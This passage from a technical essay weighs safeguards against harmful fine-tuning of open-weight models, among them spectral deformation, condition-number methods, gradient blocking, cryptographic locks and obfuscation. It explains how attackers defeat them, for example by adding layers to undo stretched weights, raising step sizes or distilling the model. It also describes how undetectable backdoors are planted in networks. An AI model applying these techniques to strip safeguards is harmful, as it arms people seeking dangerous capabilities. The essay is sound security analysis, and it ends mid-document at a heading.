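Rosati and colleagues considered three ways to lengthen the attacker's training. The first is to trap the weights in a poor local minimum, a point from which every direction leads uphill. Such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and a little random noise can move the weights out of them. The second is to start the weights further from the harmful solution, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and methods designed to increase the distance haven't worked. The remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss surface.

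A defender can raise curvature by changing the model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that turn one layer's output into the next layer's input. Multiplying by any matrix rotates the input, stretches it by a separate factor in each of several perpendicular directions, and rotates it again. These stretch factors are the matrix's singular values.

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a number $\alpha$. It also inserts a new layer beside each altered matrix to shrink the same directions by the same factor. In the simplest case, a single weight of 1 becomes a weight of 1,000 followed by one of 0.001. The output is unchanged, but adding 0.001 to the second weight doubles it, whereas adding 0.001 to the original weight would have raised it by 0.1%. With a squared error, the curvature in that direction is a million times what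 it was.

In a deep network the effect is less direct. A change to the first layer passes through the second on its way to the third, so the second layer's matrix appears in the formula for how the first and third interact. Rosati and colleagues prove that the network's largest curvature is at least that matrix's largest singular value, multiplied by factors for the neighbouring layers and for how well the stretched directions line up with the directions of those layers. The bound can fall to zero if they don't line up, so SpecDef stretches several directions in several layers.

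An attacker can respond to higher curvature by taking smaller steps, but many language models stop learning at step sizes below about $10^{-6}$. One likely reason is that each weight is stored to only a few significant digits, so very small changes are lost to rounding. If $\alpha$ is large enough, every step size is either so large that training diverges or too small to have any effect.

SpecDef needs no training data. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds. A treated model's scores on standard tests changed by at most one percentage point, even with $\alpha$ set to one billion.

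### Where training diverges

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, with SpecDef applied to the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. In one test the attacker tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge to a model that had been through unlearning. In the other, the attacker fine-tuned the ordinary model on harmful answers. Each run ended when the model scored above 60% on the attacker's test or diverged, defined as its perplexity doubling. The table covers five step sizes, with three runs at each.

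| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Restoring biology knowledge | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 60% after 26 to 120 updates | 60% after 40 to 293 updates |
| 1,000 | Every run diverged, except at the smallest step size | At least one run in three diverged at each step size |
| 2,500 | Every run diverged | At least one run in three diverged at each step size |
| 10,000 | Every run diverged | Every run diverged at the largest step size only |
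| 1 million | Every run diverged | Every run diverged |

The attacks on GPT-OSS-20B trained only a small set of added weights. Without a defence, they took between 193 and 580 updates, depending on the step size. A multiplier of 1,000 did not reliably stop them, but with a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged after about ten updates. Earlier defences, including TAR, had failed when the attacker varied the step size.

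A multiplier that is too small can make the attack faster. On GPT-OSS-20B, at the smallest step size tested, the undefended model took 580 updates to reach 61%. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, the average was already 67% after 16 updates. Harmful fine-tuning of Llama also sped up, from 293 updates to about 33. At least one run in each of these groups counted as diverged, but the high averages suggest that a model can double its perplexity and still give harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues explain that stretching makes the slopes larger, which speeds up training while the steps remain stable. They intend SpecDef only for multipliers high enough to cause divergence. A developer who sets the multiplier too low could therefore reduce the attacker's cost, $A$.

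They also tried three optimisers that adjust their steps to the curvature. The most effective, Muon, still diverged in every run once $\alpha$ reached 100,000.

Rosati and colleagues follow Henderson and colleagues in counting collapse as a success for the defence, which is fair if the attacker gives up after one attempt. But a diverged run uses only about ten of the attacker's updates, which leaves plenty for trying other methods. SpecDef also fails the trainability condition completely, because it blocks training on all data, harmful or not.

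### A limit on what stretching can buy

The paper's limit theorem gives the price of undoing this kind of defence. Suppose the largest stretch in any of a network's $n$ layers is $M$. By adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers, the attacker can bring the largest stretch down to

$$M^{1/k}$$

without changing what the network computes. The reason is simple arithmetic. Stretching by a million has the same effect as stretching by 100 three times in a row, and each of the smaller stretches is much easier to train through.

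If training can tolerate a stretch of $m$, the attacker needs

$$k \ge \frac{\log M}{\log m}$$

With $m$ at 100, a stretch of $10^6$ requires $k = 3$ and a stretch of $10^{12}$ requires $k = 6$. The attacker's work grows roughly in proportion to $k$, so making the stretch a million times larger only doubles that work, the same increase a cipher designer gets by adding one bit to the key.

Tests on Llama with a single protected layer fit the formula. One extra layer was enough to undo a multiplier of 100,000, two were enough for a million, and three for a billion. With these extra layers, the attacks took between 30 and 130 updates, compared with 80 on the unprotected model.

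A second theorem determines how far the result extends beyond SpecDef. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't magnify their inputs much. Under those conditions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. The result therefore covers any defence that relies on unlimited curvature while leaving the outputs unchanged. Rosati and colleagues also claim that every method of maximising the length of harmful training is vulnerable to this attack. This broader claim is less well supported, because they dismissed local minima and distance based on earlier research, without proving that both would fail.

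The theorem also gives an upper bound on the attacker's work but no lower bound. The paper acknowledges that plain SpecDef isn't secure even without this attack, since the compensating layers are in the downloaded file and an attacker could combine them with the layers they offset.

### The price on a small model

To measure how difficult the attack is when every layer is protected, Rosati and colleagues used SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters that refuses harmful requests. Without SpecDef, ten updates were enough to make more than 70% of its answers harmful. Applying SpecDef to every layer increased the model to 876 million parameters, so honest users must store and run a model more than twice as large.

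The strongest protection tested had a multiplier of 10 million. Undoing it enlarged the model to 4.99 billion parameters and raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes. The paper describes this growth as tenfold, but the parameter count and the memory figures both give a factor of 5.7. The average time per update rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If the attack still needs ten updates, it takes 75 seconds instead of 27.

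Training from scratch would take much longer. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 360-million-parameter model needs 7.2 billion tokens, and the usual formula gives

$$6 \times (3.6 \times 10^{8}) \times (7.2 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

Pretraining the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take between ten and eleven hours on one H100 at the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved, and would cost about $17. If the attack ran on a similar chip, it cost about three cents. In that case, SpecDef raised the removal ratio from roughly 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 500. Both ratios probably make the defence look stronger than it is, because developers tend to train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and matching such a model would cost more than $17.

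Raising the multiplier further would not close the gap. To slow the attack by a factor of 500, $k$ would have to be about 500 times larger, which means raising the stretch from ten million to its 500th power, or $10^{3500}$. The common 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent numbers much above $10^{38}$.

### Accidents and determined attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish between a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to remove the safeguard, and a security regime, in which somebody is. They recommend slowing training only in the safety regime. They write that even a substantial cost would deter only attackers with little skill or money, and they exclude anyone who can afford to train a model from scratch or distil one.

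Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard, so accidental loss is worth preventing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies this loss by comparing the curvature of each layer before and after harmless fine-tuning. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may never notice that the model has stopped refusing harmful requests. The company also has no reason to add layers or look for a way around a defence, so the limit theorem matters little here.

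But SpecDef would protect this company by preventing it from fine-tuning the model at all. A useful defence against accidents has to slow harmful training without slowing harmless training. Rosati and colleagues suggest doing this by linking particular kinds of data to specific singular values.

Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues took up that problem later in 2026, in *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. A finite-sample guarantee holds when the developer has only a limited number of examples of the relevant data, as any developer collecting harmful text would. In their paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues describe work of this kind as leaving the model's outputs unchanged and giving guarantees under specified assumptions about the attack. To the extent that such a method depends on very high curvature in the weights, the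 limit theorem should apply to it too.

### Condition numbers and flat regions

Zheng and colleagues had already aimed at harmful training alone in *Model immunization from a condition number perspective* (2025). The condition number, $\kappa$, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, so it is 100 in the two-weight example. Their method makes $\kappa$ as large as possible for the harmful task, and they tested it on linear models and image networks. It rests on a standard result for gradient descent on an error that curves upward in every direction:

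$$\lVert\theta_t - \theta_*\rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_*$ are the weights at the start, after $t$ updates and at the lowest point. When $\kappa$ is large, the right-hand side shrinks slowly. But as *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out, this is an upper limit on the remaining distance, and the true distance may shrink much faster. The two-weight model shows how. If $b$ starts at zero, training takes one update, however large $\kappa$ is.

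The paper adds a bound in the other direction. In outline, the error left after $t$ updates satisfies

$$E_t - E_* \ge q^{\,t}(E_0 - E_*) - c\sum_{i<t} q^{\,t-1-i}\,\lVert\nabla E(\theta_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $E_*$ is the lowest possible error and $c$ depends on the step size. $q$ is $1 - 1/\kappa$ for very small steps and $(1 - 1/\kappa)^3$ for larger ones. The error stays high only if $\kappa$ is large and the slopes are small. The paper's method, BECON, therefore trains the model towards a plateau, where a step of harmful training hardly reduces the harmful error. It also raises the condition number $\kappa$, using the slopes on small batches of harmful data to estimate curvature with little compute.

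This bound is the right kind for a defender because it limits the attacker's progress. However, it depends on the slope at every point along the attack, and the developer can measure only the first slope before release. Once the weights leave the plateau, the slopes may grow until the right-hand side is negative and the bound no longer limits the attacker. The bound also assumes that the error curves upward in every direction and that the attacker uses the whole dataset for each update. Neither assumption holds in ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

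In tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the protection weakened as the attacker trained for longer or took larger steps. After five passes through the harmful data, 1% of the protected model's answers were harmful, compared with 43% for TAR. The protected model's share rose to 27% after 20 passes and 50% after 50. Raising the step size from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ increased it from 1% to 48%. Rosati and colleagues had predicted that simple versions of this approach would be vulnerable to larger steps, because an attacker can take them safely on a flat loss surface.

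BECON did better in a test closer to the accidental case. A provider fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples from a customer, mostly school mathematics problems but 20% harmful material. The provider controlled the training, so the customer could not change the step size to get around the defence. With ordinary safety training, 23.9% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful afterwards. Raising the condition number alone reduced this only to 20.1%, while the plateau alone reduced it to 10.4% and the two together to 3.7%. The model learned the mathematics at least as well as without the defence.

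### Blocking the slope altogether

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to stop harmful examples from producing any gradient in most of the network. During training, an error signal passes backwards from the last layer to the first, and each layer uses it to adjust its weights. The researchers insert a component meant to let this signal through for harmless examples and block it for harmful ones.

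The component applies a fixed matrix $W$ to the network's internal representation $h$ of each token and computes

$$O(h) = \left((hW)h^{\mathsf T}\right)h$$

If $h$ were a single number and $W$ a single weight $w$, this would be $wh^3$, whose slope is $3wh^2$. When $w$ is zero, the slope is also zero and nothing passes back to earlier layers. With a full matrix, the developer can choose $W$ so that $hW$ is zero for a collection of harmful examples but not for others. Such a $W$ exists if the harmful representations leave some directions unused (their null space). Every term in the slope contains either $hW$ or the same product with $W$ transposed, so the harmful examples have no effect on earlier layers.

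The component also distorts the representation, so a second component reverses the distortion and restores the model's normal output. But by the chain rule, an operation followed by its exact inverse has a slope of 1, so the two components together would let the error signal through unchanged. The blocking therefore has to come from how the software calculates slopes. Huang and colleagues implement it as a gate on the backward signal, which closes when $hW$ is small enough relative to $h$.

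Across six combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tuning left the success rate of attacks close to its level before release. The attackers had one 80-gigabyte chip and around 100 harmful examples. On harder data, the gate was less able to block harmful examples without also blocking harmless ones. The developer sets the threshold using its own harmful examples, and according to the paper, protection should extend to similar examples but not to every kind of harm.

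Those attackers could train most of the weights however they liked, but Huang and colleagues did not let them delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protective component. They justify this by saying that such attacks require substantially more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They describe a "partially protected" release in which the developer secures the component by freezing it, encrypting it or entangling it with the rest of the model, but they do not build a finished version of that protection.

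The argument depends mostly on this assumption. In an ordinary open-weight release, $A$ is at most the effort of removing the component, which the experiments don't measure. Freezing a component is only a setting in the training software, which an attacker can change. Encryption could be a real obstacle, but only if users can run the model without being able to decrypt the component.

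## Borrowing hardness from cryptography

The evidence for the safeguards described so far is mostly failed attacks. Cryptographers rely on failed attacks too, but they concentrate on a few problems that many people have tried to solve for decades. They then prove by reduction that anyone who breaks a new scheme could also solve one of those problems, so the proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet. TaylorMLP, the weight-release scheme that Yang and colleagues broke, had no such proof.

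Digital signatures are a standard example. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They prove that a method for forging signatures could be used to reverse the function.

For a safeguard, the reduction would have to show that anyone who can turn the released weights into a harmful model for less than some fraction of $S$ could also solve a hard problem $X$. To prove this, a theorist would disguise an instance of $X$ as a released model, give it to the attacker, and read the solution off the harmful model the attacker returns. But there is no obvious place to hide the instance in ordinary trained weights. The reduction also can't raise $A$ above $S$, so even a problem that takes $2^{128}$ steps to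 solve would only block the shortcuts.

### Keys and trusted chips

The simplest way to use cryptography is to make the model work only for people with a key. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, attach a signature check to an image classifier. A user with the right key gets the classifier's real predictions, and anyone else gets output from the checking circuit. The check runs beside the classifier without altering it, so accuracy doesn't drop. The proofs assume an adversary who can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. But someone who downloads the file can run the classifier without the check, so this kind of lock adds almost nothing to $A$ for an open-weight model.

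A developer could instead encrypt the whole file with a standard cipher and give the key to approved users. Decryption happens once and takes little compute, but each approved user then has an ordinary copy of the weights, and a single leak permanently ends the protection. Ngo and colleagues also describe a way to trace leaks. Each user gets a personal signature, and the owner keeps a set of test inputs that the model handles well only with that signature. Tracing may discourage people from leaking a model, but it doesn't make a leaked model harder to retrain.

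Attested hardware keeps the decrypted weights away from the user. The chip contains a key that its owner cannot read, and the chip can prove to the developer which program it is running. The developer sends the decryption key only to chips running an approved program, which might screen requests and block fine-tuning on unapproved data. The chip computes on unencrypted numbers, so the slowdown can be modest.

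The protection depends on the physical assumption that nobody can extract the weights from any of the chips. Yang and colleagues discuss a related approach, which builds a network into a circuit that works only in a particular configuration. They note that its security depends on the transformation being hard to invert, which is presumed rather than supported by a reduction to an established problem. Suppose extracting the weights from a chip costs $1 million. Then $A$ is at most a little over $1 million for the first attacker, and much less for everyone who gets a copy afterwards. A developer might find that acceptable, but the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, since users could alter it only in ways the developer had approved.

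### A genomic lock without a key

Developers of genomic models such as Evo 2 often leave viruses that infect humans out of the training data. In *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*, Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone can undo this by fine-tuning on viral genomes, which are widely available. They therefore tested a "weight lock" on Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2.

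The lock is the spectral deformation method of Rosati and colleagues, which stretches some of the weight matrices so that ordinary training diverges. Despite its name, it has no key and doesn't rely on a hard mathematical problem. It worked against attackers who knew nothing about it. Fine-tuning all the weights left the model significantly worse than before at predicting how dangerous a virus is and which hosts it infects. Training only a small set of added weights didn't improve the model's abilities either.

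An attacker who understood the lock recovered the ability to predict how dangerous a virus is, using more computation. This would be expected from the limit theorem for spectral deformation, and because $A$ is a minimum, the informed attacker determines its value. The lock may still be useful against people who give up when standard software fails, but a bioRxiv preprint with a public code repository makes it rather easy to become an informed attacker.

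### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it. The encryption's security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers have studied these problems extensively and believe they are hard even for quantum computers.

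The running cost is enormous. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes a system that runs an 8-billion-parameter model on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, using one H100. An earlier system took 1,651.9 seconds and the new one is 4.51 times as fast, which works out at about 366 seconds. An unencrypted pass needs about

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 128 \approx 2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

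An unencrypted pass would take about five thousandths of a second at the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved in pretraining, so encryption makes the model tens of thousands of times slower. At $1.60 per chip-hour, each encrypted pass costs about 16 cents.

That system encrypts the user's input and leaves the weights readable, which protects a customer's privacy. A safeguard would need to encrypt the weights instead. If a developer published weights encrypted under its own key, anyone could run the model, but only the developer could read the answers. Giving out the key would unlock the weights as well as the answers. If the developer decrypted each answer on request, users would again depend on a hosted service, and hosting the model directly would be far cheaper.

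Encryption also wouldn't stop people from changing the weights, because training consists of the same additions and multiplications as running the model. But it would make training much slower. If encrypted training were even 10,000 times slower than normal, the 34-chip-hour attack by O'Brien and colleagues would take 340,000 chip-hours, more than 20 times as long as pretraining their model. Training a new model from scratch would be faster for an attacker, so by this route the removal ratio would be 1. However, harmless fine-tuning would slow down just as much, which violates the trainability condition.

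In secure multi-party computation, the developer and user run the model together without revealing the weights to the user or the input to the developer. Yang and colleagues say both methods require orders of magnitude more resources than ordinary use, too many for real-time or large-scale language models. Multi-party computation also requires the developer to take part in producing every answer, which defeats much of the purpose of releasing a model.

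### Obfuscating the network

Program obfuscation would let anyone run the published file and read its answers without a key. It rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its workings are very hard to understand. The main formal version is indistinguishability obfuscation, which applies to any two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input, such as one that computes $x + x$ and one that computes $2x$. After one of them is obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can tell which one was the original.

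*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that if obfuscation is possible for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, it is also possible for neural networks. The procedure converts the network to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back. Cryptographers have candidate methods for obfuscating circuits, based on assumptions about other hard problems. The resulting network would probably take too much computation to run in practice. Even before obfuscation, writing a network in logic gates turns each multiplication into hundreds of operations. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

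To use obfuscation as a safeguard, a developer could combine a model with a filter for harmful requests and obfuscate the two as a single program. Obfuscation is formally guaranteed to hide only which of several equivalent programs the developer started with, so someone might still be able to separate the model from the filter. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) discuss a similar limitation in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They suggest that obfuscation might make a hidden mechanism harder to remove without ruining the model, but that the guarantee is too weak to make the mechanism undetectable.

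Goldwasser and Rothblum proved an encouraging theoretical result in 2007: indistinguishability obfuscation hides at least as much about a program as any other obfuscation method whose output is a similar size. So if a model and filter can be combined in a way that nobody can separate, applying indistinguishability obfuscation to a version of suitable size should also prevent separation. Nobody has shown that such a combination is possible for a useful language model.

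With a stronger kind of obfuscation, the file would reveal only what someone could learn by using the program. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can do this for every program, though it may be possible for particular ones. A guarded model obfuscated this well would be equivalent to a perfectly guarded hosted service, so it would meet the simulation form of the criterion, though not necessarily the from-scratch form.

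### Copying the model

A useful model has to answer questions, and anyone who collects the answers can train another model on them. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their signature check doesn't prevent this. They suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring users to identify themselves, but a developer can't enforce either on a model running on someone else's computer.

If the locked model gives only harmless answers, the copy will have no harmful knowledge either. But it also won't have the lock. The attacker can make the copy at some cost $D$ and then teach it the harmful subject. With $G$ and $K$ again standing for the costs of a general education and of the harmful subject,

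$$\frac{A}{S} \le \frac{D+K}{G+K}$$

No cryptographic lock can raise the ratio above this limit as long as users can read the answers, but the limit need not be very low. Epoch AI guessed that distillation makes broad ability several times cheaper to obtain. If copying costs a fifth as much as ordinary pretraining and $K$ is small, the limit is about 0.2. The ratio for TAR was at most about 1 in 5,400, so a lock that forced attackers to copy the model could have a ratio roughly a thousand times higher.

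A lock could also make copying more expensive by slowing the model down. Four billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. At the speed of the encrypted Llama model, collecting that many would take 31 million passes and cost about $5 million, even if the attacker could use the predictions for all 128 tokens in each pass. An honest user who needs only a thousand passes would pay $160. This gap resembles those studied in fine-grained cryptography, because the attacker needs far more answers than most honest users do. But $160 is a lot to pay for a thousand short passes, and a company with millions of requests would look much like someone copying the model.

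Letting users fine-tune the model creates a bigger problem. To be useful for fine-tuning, a locked model must change its behaviour to fit new data. A vaccine laboratory would want to train it on virology papers, and an attacker might use many of the same papers. Cryptography can prove who approved a dataset or that nobody has altered it since, but it can't determine what someone intends to do with the resulting model.

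With attested hardware, a developer could allow fine-tuning only on datasets it has inspected and signed. The laboratory would then have to show the developer its unpublished research and wait for approval whenever the data changed. Many organisations choose open-weight models so they can keep their data to themselves. If the hardware accepted uninspected data, the attacker could run harmful fine-tuning on it, and $A$ would be close to the ordinary cost of that fine-tuning.

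### Hardness planted in the weights

The best proof that a neural network can contain a cryptographically hard problem comes from research on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could add a backdoor, then charge applicants to learn which small changes to their details, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, would guarantee approval.

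Their first construction in the 2022 paper adds a signature check to an existing model $h$. It treats part of each input as a possible signature $\sigma$, and reads the rest as a message made up of data $w$ and a requested answer $y$, which is 0 or 1:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

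The backdoored model $\tilde h$ contains only the public key. Anyone who found an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ gave different answers would have forged a signature, and could therefore reverse a one-way function. This reduction is complete and works for any model. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one. The backdoor also takes little computation to run, since some signature checks fit in a network only four layers deep.

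A developer might try to use the same mechanism as a safeguard by making the model give hazardous answers only when a request carries a valid signature. The theorem would guarantee that nobody without the secret key could write such a request. But the theorem covers only inputs to a fixed model, and someone with the weights can change the model. The difficulty of forging a signature therefore gives no lower bound on $A$.

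The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect every weight. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers and trains only the last layer. Each unit in the first layer computes $\cos(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle + b))$, where $x$ is the input, $g$ is a list of random weights, $b$ is a random number, and $\langle g,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $g$ and $x$. A malicious trainer chooses a secret list $s$ and draws each $g$ so that $\langle g,s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to the input then shifts each cosine by half a turn:

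$$\cos\!\left(2\pi(\langle g,x+s\rangle+b)\right) \approx -\cos\!\left(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)\right)$$

Every unit changes sign, and so does the model's decision. The weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know $s$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient method of telling the weights from random numbers would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The trainer can follow the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random number generator.

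This proves that cryptographic hardness can survive full access to the weights. But the network has only one hidden layer, and the proof doesn't cover further training of that layer. The paper leaves open whether such a backdoor can withstand gradient descent. Kalavasis and colleagues later extended undetectability to models trained by any method, if the developer obfuscates the model before release. Their method also prevents people from making new triggers after seeing old ones, which the random-feature backdoor does not.

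The 2022 paper has another theorem that seems closer to tamper resistance. For any neural network, there is an equivalent one, only a constant factor larger and one layer deeper, that gradient descent never changes. The result needs no cryptographic assumption. It works by storing the weights with enough redundancy that changing any single one has no effect. In a simplified version, a model stores three copies of a weight $w$ and uses their median. If one copy changes slightly, the median is still $w$:

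$$\operatorname{median}(w+\delta,\,w,\,w) = w$$

The slope of the error with respect to each copy is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves all three unchanged. Against that attack alone, the recovery time is infinite. However, changing two copies together changes the median, and an attacker doesn't have to use plain gradient descent. The zero slope also blocks harmless fine-tuning completely. The theorem holds for every loss function and every number of updates, but it gives no useful lower bound on $A$.

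### What training cannot hide

Developers usually add safeguards by training on examples, but *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this can't produce a cryptographically hidden trigger. Suppose a trainer has a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers, and teaches it to a model using 1,000 labelled examples. Anyone else with 1,000 such examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the trainer can't teach it to the model either.

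Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The trainer's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret was a key that could be recovered only by solving a hard lattice problem.

The result assumes that the defender can get labelled examples of the trigger, which may be difficult in practice. It covers reconstructing the rule, but not removing the behaviour without knowing the rule. For safeguards, it implies that a developer can't restrict an ability to users with a cryptographic password just by fine-tuning on examples of right and wrong passwords. The hardness has to come from somewhere else, such as weights written directly into the file or the random numbers used in training.

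### Removing what nobody can find

Even if a mechanism is impossible to find, it may be easy to remove. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. They study defenders removing backdoors, whereas it is an attacker who would remove a safeguard, so a result that helps backdoor defense may be bad for safeguards, and vice versa.

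Their introductory example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some limit, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. The $u$ cancels out. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Repeating this 101 times with different values of $u$ and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to about 1% or less, without the user learning which inputs were corrupted.

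The same idea works for some functions that models learn. If the right answers follow a linear function of $n$ inputs, learning it from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to $n$. To get a clean answer for one suspicious input, a user can instead query the existing model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolate. Repeating this and taking the median protects against the few points where the model is badly wrong. This method needs no new examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with $n$. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor proportional to $n$.

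Goldwasser and colleagues require removal to take substantially fewer resources than training from scratch, since anyone who distrusts a model can discard it and start again. This is the comparison between $A$ and $S$ from the perspective of the person doing the removal. In some of their results, the difference is very large.

Parity functions are the clearest case. A parity function outputs whether a secret subset of its $n$ input bits contains an odd number of ones. Learning the subset from random examples, some with wrong labels, is a standard hard problem in cryptography. But an attacker who has a model that is right on 90% of inputs can choose a random input, flip one bit and check whether the model's answer changes. If it does, that bit is probably in the subset. Both answers are right at least 80% of the time, so about 50 repetitions per bit are enough to be confident. With 1,000 bits,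 that takes around 100,000 queries. The attacker then knows the whole function, including its values on inputs where the model was wrong.

Here a cryptographic assumption makes $S$ very large while $A$ stays very small, so the removal ratio is near zero. To show that a model meets the criterion, a developer therefore has to prove that the harmful task is still hard for someone who has the model, not only that it is hard to learn from scratch.

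The theorems don't transfer directly to most safeguards because they assume that the model is already right on nearly all inputs and that the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. A model that refuses every harmful request, or that never learned the subject, is wrong on most of the inputs an attacker cares about. The theorems are more relevant to a safeguard that interferes with only a few special inputs.

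Some functions do make removal hard. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function at one randomly chosen input and almost nowhere else. A defender who has the full program must decide whether a given input is the one that was changed. If functions of that type can be learned efficiently, the defender can learn the function from the program's outputs on random inputs, then compare the learned function with the program on the suspicious input. For small decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests, a faster defence works when inputs are uniformly random, and it takes no longer than running the tree once. For general circuits of moderate size, however, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic tools do, including indistinguishability obfuscation.

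Goldwasser and colleagues give a simpler example that comes close to the from-scratch criterion. In it, a function assigns a random 0 or 1 to each of $2^n$ inputs. Knowing some of the answers doesn't help anyone predict the others, so a query to an existing model is no more useful than a fresh example. If someone can produce a clean model using $k$ examples and $q$ queries, someone without the old model can do as well with about $2(k+q)$ examples on average. If queries and examples count equally, the removal ratio is at least about one half.

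That bound needs no unproved assumption about computation, but it covers only people who query the model without looking inside. It also depends on the function having no pattern at all. Language models are useful because the patterns they learn from some texts help them with others, and the same patterns help an attacker who fine-tunes one.

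## Why lower bounds are hard to prove for neural networks

To prove that a safeguard meets the from-scratch criterion, a developer needs a lower bound on the attacker's cost, $A$, that covers every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a growing family of methods aims to make removal cost nearly as much as full retraining, but that nobody has yet demonstrated mathematical guarantees on a model of frontier size. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has many theorems about how hard it is to train neural networks, but none of them bounds $A$.

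### Hard examples and ordinary ones

In 1988 Blum and Rivest proved that training a network of just three nodes is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the subset it can also solve quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The network has two hidden nodes and an output node. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds fit a given list of examples. Blum and Rivest disguise a puzzle as such a list. In the puzzle, a club must divide its members into two teams so that no committee ends up entirely on one team. The network has one input per member, and there are three kinds of example:

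- With every input at 0, the output should be on.
- With one member's input at 1 and the rest at 0, the output should be off.
- With the inputs of one committee's members at 1 and the rest at 0, the output should be on.

A few further examples force the output node to switch on only when both hidden nodes do. Every single-member example must then switch off at least one hidden node. A member goes on team 1 if its example switches off the first node, and on team 2 otherwise. The first node is on when every input is 0, so its threshold $t$ is negative, and each member of team 1 must have a weight of $t$ or less. If a committee sat entirely on team 1, its members' weights would add up to $t$ or less, so the first node would be off and the network would get that committee's example wrong. The club therefore has a legal division if and only if some set of weights fits the examples.

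Some lists of examples are very hard to fit, unless P equals NP. This doesn't show that any particular list is hard, and harmful texts don't encode committee puzzles. An attacker also doesn't have to use a three-node network, and Blum and Rivest describe a case in which switching to a richer network makes training easy. The unprotected version of the model acquired the harmful ability by ordinary training, which is direct evidence about how hard that ability is to learn.

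An attacker can also settle for an imperfect fit, though in some optimisation problems this doesn't help. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's proof in October of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for a range of problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard. But this is again hardness in the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) showed that one common kind of reduction can't turn NP-completeness into hardness for typical cases unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is wrong.

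### Who has to find the trap

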